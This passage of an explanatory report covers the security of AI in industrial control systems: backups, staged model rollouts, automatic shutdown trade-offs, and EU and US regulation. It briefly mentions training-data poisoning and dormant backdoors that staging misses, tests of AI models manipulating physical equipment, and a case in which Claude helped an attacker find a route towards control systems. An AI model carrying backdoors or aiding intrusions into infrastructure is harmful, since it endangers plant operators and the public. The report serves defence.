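Backups belong offline, because an intruder who can reach them over the network can delete or encrypt them. For a controller, CISA and its co-authors recommend backing up the control logic, the inputs and outputs, and the start-up values, with a full backup immediately before and after every change. The plant also needs licensed engineering software on site, because staff may otherwise be unable to load the backed-up program. The Polish heat plant recovered quickly because it had such backups. For devices with no backup function, printed documentation may be the only record.

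To be able to restore an AI component, a plant should store the model file, its settings, its checksum and the matching version of the inference server. It should also keep older copies. If an attacker poisoned the training data in March and the plant notices in June, a model saved in May may already be unsafe, so the plant has to be able to restore a copy from February.

Spare controllers shorten an outage when attackers lock or destroy the originals. But a spare of the same model has the same flaws, and attackers can lock it too if staff connect it to the same exposed modem, so staff need to secure the modem first. Spares also help operators keep running longer if a supplier disappears. In the SANS survey, only 10% of respondents thought they could operate indefinitely without their main automation vendor, and 58% expected to stop within a year.

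Staged updates limit the harm from a bad new version. A company with 100 sites might install a new model at five of them and wait a week, so an error like CrowdStrike's would stop five sites instead of 100. Before the first installation, engineers can run the new model in the background on live data and compare its answers with the old model's, without any equipment acting on the new answers. Staging finds faults that show up soon, but not a backdoor that stays inactive until a certain date or pattern appears.

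When an update fixes a security flaw, waiting leaves the other 95 sites vulnerable for another week, and attackers exploited the LMDeploy flaw in less than 13 hours. A company can reasonably roll out an urgent fix to an exposed server in stages over a few hours, and a new model over several weeks.

### Whether software should be allowed to stop the plant

Security software can respond to a suspected attack automatically, for example by cutting a connection, blocking a command or shutting down the process. The argument for allowing this is speed, since a security analyst called during the night will often respond too late. In Booz Allen's tests, AI models manipulated physical equipment in just over 16 minutes. Respondents to the SANS survey detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years.

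However, a mistaken shutdown can do as much damage as an attack. The zero trust guide warns that abruptly isolating OT systems can stop production or even cause a safety incident. An attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown can also cause one without reaching a controller. If many sites follow the same rule, they may all disconnect at once, as the data centres in Virginia did.

Safety instrumented systems have shut plants down automatically for decades, and few engineers object. These systems act on a physical measurement, such as a water level of 3,000 mm, which leaves little room for interpretation. But software that monitors network traffic has to guess at people's intentions. Intruders often use the plant's own engineering tools, so an engineer making an urgent repair at night can look just like an intruder.

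Whether an automatic response is worth the cost of false alarms also depends on the action it takes. Suppose a plant expects a serious attack once in 20 years, costing €5 million, and its detection software raises two false alarms a year. An automatic shutdown costs €200,000 each time and would prevent 80% of the expected loss. Cutting the vendors' remote access costs €2,000 each time and would prevent half of the expected loss.

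| Automatic response | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the process | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| Cut remote access | €4,000 | €125,000 |

With these invented figures, the plant should automate the disconnection but not the shutdown. If an attack could kill people, comparing costs is not enough, and a plant may be right to accept many false shutdowns.

CISA and its co-authors want plants to decide in advance which systems to disconnect, when, and who has the authority to do it. An intruder on the safety network can justify stopping the process immediately despite the financial loss, but a compromised engineering workstation that is already disconnected may not. They also advise plants to define narrowly what security software may block, so that it doesn't interfere with operators' work.

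An AI component is a good candidate for automatic action because withdrawing its permission to write set points is quick and easy to reverse. The process keeps running under conventional control, provided the plant has maintained that control and its staff have practised the switch.

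## Laws, standards and public programmes

Most advice on protecting AI in control systems is voluntary, including the joint guidance that NSA and its partners published in December 2025. Each binding rule covers only some of the companies in the supply chain, which runs from software developers to equipment operators. US rules mostly bind operators, while the EU has recently given manufacturers more duties.

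| Rule | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Medium-sized and large operators in energy, transport, water and parts of manufacturing | National laws were due in October 2024, and many countries were late |
| NERC CIP standards (US) | Companies that own or run the high-voltage grid | Binding |
| TSA security directives (US) | Major pipelines and railways | Issued from 2021 and repeatedly renewed; permanent rule proposed in November 2024 |
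| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure companies | Passed in 2022; final rule under White House review in November 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of connected hardware and software | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| UN R155 | Vehicle manufacturers | Covers all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 |
| IEC 62443 | Operators, integrators and manufacturers | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
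| AI Act (EU) | Providers and users of AI | High-risk rules from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| NIST profile for AI in critical infrastructure | Operators and their suppliers | Voluntary; in development since April 2026 |

### Operators

NIS2 requires operators to assess their risks, keep backups, handle vulnerabilities and check the security of their suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. Fines for the most important operators can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state must write these duties into its own law. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so.

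A reporting duty also depends on the operator recognising an attack, which the Polish heat plant at first did not.

The US grid has more specific rules. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards sort computer systems by how much harm their failure could do to the grid. Companies must check for new security patches for high- and medium-impact systems at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install a relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk without it. A patch that comes out just after a check could go uninstalled for 70 days, and a plan can postpone installation further. Low-impact systems have much lighter rules, and the standards do not cover most local distribution networks.

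An AI component falls under the CIP standards if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that predicts next month's maintenance would not meet that test, but the patch deadlines generally apply to it if it shares a protected network with a substation's controllers.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began regulating pipeline cybersecurity after a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline in May 2021. Its directives for pipelines and railways require companies to report incidents within 24 hours, separate operational technology (OT) from office networks and patch their software.

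Most other American companies can still choose whether to tell CISA about an attack. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. It will cover an estimated 316,244 organisations if the final rule keeps the proposed scope, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November.

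Many companies that commented on the proposal wanted a narrower scope and a closer fit with other federal rules. A single incident at a utility can already require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, as the consultancy AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

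### Manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers most connected products sold in the EU, including PLCs, edge devices and commercial inference software. Manufacturers must now report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They report these through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026).

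The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The law firm Freshfields explains that a flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Forescout's laboratory attacks and Wiz's research on Triton would therefore not trigger a report, however serious the flaws were.

These reports go to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), not to the public. The CSIRT normally shares them with its counterparts in other countries, but the European Commission notes that it can delay this on security grounds in exceptional circumstances. A delay makes sense when no fix exists, because a leaked report could help other attackers. Plants mostly depend on the manufacturer for information, and the CRA requires it to tell affected users about the flaw and what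 they can do.

From 11 December 2027 manufacturers must also fix flaws without delay, provide security updates separately from new features where they can, and draw up component inventories. Separate updates suit factories, which have less to test if a patch changes nothing else. Manufacturers must support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Equipment that normally lasts longer should get longer support, but the manufacturer sets the period. A plant that expects to keep a controller for 15 years should check when support ends before buying it.

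The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) does much less for older equipment. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but the duty to fix flaws in them applies only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. The maker of an unmodified 2015 controller must therefore report attacks that exploit a flaw in it, but the CRA does not require the maker to write a patch.

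Cars have their own rule, UN R155. To get a new model approved, a manufacturer must show that it manages cyber risks during development, production and use, and it must keep monitoring for attacks after the sale. The EU, Japan and many other countries apply the rule, but the United States does not. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most 718 sports cars in the EU in 2024 because their older electronics did not comply. These withdrawals do not show how many attacks the rule prevents.

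IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels according to the attacker a system should withstand. Level 2 assumes a deliberate attacker with simple tools and general skills, while level 3 assumes one who knows control systems. AI weakens that distinction. The Monterrey attacker had no meaningful knowledge of OT, but Claude identified a route towards the control systems. Operators who chose level 2 because they expected only attackers without that knowledge have reason to reconsider.

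### AI providers and deployers

The EU AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses it. The strictest rules for industry apply to high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records, allow human oversight and protect the system against attack. AI counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Safety components built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, can also count.

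These rules were due to apply to critical infrastructure from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

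The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control. But an AI system counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider calls it. The Fadhili agents would be hard to classify if they ran in Europe. They optimise performance by saving steam and solvent, but they control a process that handles poisonous gas. The plant's separate safety functions would support the argument that a failure of the agents alone would not endanger anyone.

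AI requirements for factory machinery are now handled separately. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the Commission must write the relevant requirements into the EU's machinery rules, with effect from 2 August 2028. The 2026 regulation also clarifies that a high-risk system that meets the CRA's essential cybersecurity requirements generally meets those of the AI Act too. This spares manufacturers a second assessment but makes the quality of CRA assessments more important.

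The United States has no comparable federal law for AI in control systems. NIST is instead developing a voluntary profile, a guide that applies its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The April 2026 concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), describes a profile that would help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need. Its examples include robots with fail-safe controllers and monitoring systems that detect when conditions have moved outside the tested range. The note gives no completion date for the profile. Once it is finished, a utility could make its requirements binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

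### A flaw in a substation's AI computer

Suppose a European grid company buys an edge device for a substation in 2028. A model on the device estimates a transformer's temperature and advises an operator when to shift load to another transformer. The manufacturer took the device's inference server from an open-source project run by volunteers. In 2030 a researcher finds a buffer overflow in the server that an attacker can exploit without logging in.

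| Party | Duty to fix the flaw | Duty to tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source volunteers | None | None |
| Device manufacturer | Without delay during the support period, with no fixed number of days | The open-source project; if attackers exploit the flaw, also ENISA and the CSIRT within 24 hours, and affected users |
| Grid company | Must manage the risk; NIS2 itself sets no patch deadline | National authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident |
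| AI provider, if the system is high-risk | Must keep the system secure | Authorities, after a serious incident |

The manufacturer has the clearest duty because the CRA makes it responsible for the components it builds in, so it cannot refer the grid company to the open-source volunteers. A foundation or company that supports the open-source project may count as a "steward", which has lighter duties. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says stewards will use the platform "once applicable", which means December 2027 for the relevant article.

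Small changes to the case would leave much larger gaps. If the grid company had bought the device in 2026, the manufacturer would have to report attacks on it but would usually have no duty under the CRA to repair it. If the company's own engineers had installed the open-source server on a bare industrial PC, probably nobody would count as the manufacturer of the combined system. The PC's maker would be responsible for the PC, and the engineers would have to follow the server's security notices themselves.

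Whether the AI Act applies depends partly on what the provider says the model is for. "Prevents transformer fires" describes a safety function, while "makes better use of transformer capacity" sounds like optimisation, even though the same wrong advice could overheat the transformer either way. A grid company would benefit from asking the provider how it classifies the model, and why, before signing a contract.

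In the United States, the grid company would face more pressure over the same flaw, and the manufacturer less. If the substation is rated medium impact, the CIP standards give the company up to 70 days to install a patch or write a plan. The deadline starts only when a patch exists, and no general federal law requires the manufacturer to produce one. Attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, so even a company that meets every deadline would need to block access to the server in the meantime.

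A contract can close most of these gaps by specifying who follows the inference server's security notices, how many days a fix may take and whom to call at night. A large grid company can probably insist on such terms, but a small utility often has to accept the vendor's standard contract.

### Money and practical help

Small utilities also need people to do the work. Project Watershed 250, which the White House and Texas launched on 31 August 2026, offers free cybersecurity and AI tools to water systems that lack resources. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) describes it as a six-month pilot with companies including Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare. The programme began while at least 12 states were responding to suspected Iranian attacks.

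The services include security assessments and hands-on help with repairs, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. The help with repairs matters because a utility with two employees may have no time to fix the weaknesses an assessment finds. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, and Texas Cyber Command does not say in the statement how many will take part or how the state will measure success. Counting exposed controllers before and after the pilot would be a cheap and useful test before other states copy it.

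On the day of the launch, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced $11.75 million in grants to protect midsize and large drinking water systems against cyberattacks and extreme weather (EPA, 2026). The smallest systems, which have the fewest staff, cannot apply. If securing one system cost $10,000, securing every system in Texas alone would cost $74 million, more than six times the total on offer.

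AI developers and security companies started their own programmes in autumn 2026. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, mentions efforts by frontier AI companies and a foundation for US utilities set up by Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute. These programmes aim to lower costs and provide resources, but Sabin gives no budgets or results. Free access to a capable model could help a utility with firmware triage, though staff would still have to check the answers and visit sites. The utility may also come to depend on a tool it can't afford if free access ends.

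The OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group of vendors whose founders include Forescout and Nozomi Networks, wants Congress and the administration to do more. Its paper *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry. The paper's 18 recommendations aim to strengthen basic security, bring AI-based defences into OT and help operators keep working during disruptions. Strengthening basic security and helping operators keep working both fit the evidence from Poland and the American water utilities, where default passwords and exposed controllers let attackers in, and backups or manual operation limited the harm. The case for AI-based defences is less established, and the coalition's members would profit from selling them.

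### Whether to make security compulsory

Voluntary advice has not been enough for the most exposed equipment. Some owners seem to have acted on Rockwell's repeated warnings, but thousands of its controllers were still reachable from the internet in August 2026. The remaining owners may not have received the warnings, may not know that a contractor installed a modem, or may have nobody to remove it. A legal duty would get the attention of owners who missed the warnings, but would not by itself help those who have nobody to remove the modem.

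The United States has already tried to regulate the cybersecurity of water systems. In March 2023 EPA told states to check it during routine inspections. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and water industry groups joined them, arguing that EPA had skipped the normal rulemaking process. A court suspended the policy in July, and EPA withdrew it in October. Attackers hit the Aliquippa water authority the following month. The policy might not have prevented that attack, because inspections typically happen only every few years.

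The American Water Works Association (AWWA) was one of the groups that challenged EPA over that policy, but it has supported a bill to let an industry-led body write binding standards under EPA's supervision, much as NERC does for the grid. In August 2026, AWWA asked Congress for strong federal support and called water utilities "historically under-resourced" (AWWA, 2026). A mandate without funding may lead these utilities to spend less on pipes and more on paperwork.

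Another objection is that legislation is too slow. Sabin quotes John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo, who says attackers will keep the upper hand while defence depends on budget cycles and "multiyear legislative processes". CIRCIA's reporting duty, for example, has still not begun more than four years after Congress passed the law. But Gallagher also says voluntary guidance alone won't keep pace.

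Hardly anyone has measured whether mandates make industrial sites safer. The closest evidence comes from office IT. US federal agencies must fix flaws on a CISA list by set dates. In 2024, the security-ratings company Bitsight found that they met those dates considerably more often than organisations without the obligation. Federal agencies have larger security teams than a rural water utility, so the deadline may explain only part of the difference.

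Comparing the US grid with water utilities would be a weak test of whether binding rules improve security. The grid has had such rules since 2008, and the July 2026 attacks hit water utilities, but grid companies are also larger and richer, and the CIP standards don't cover most small energy sites. A better test would be to require one cheap measure, such as taking controllers off the public internet, in some states before others, and to pay for it at small utilities. Researchers could then count the exposed devices from outside the utilities' networks, as Forescout already does.
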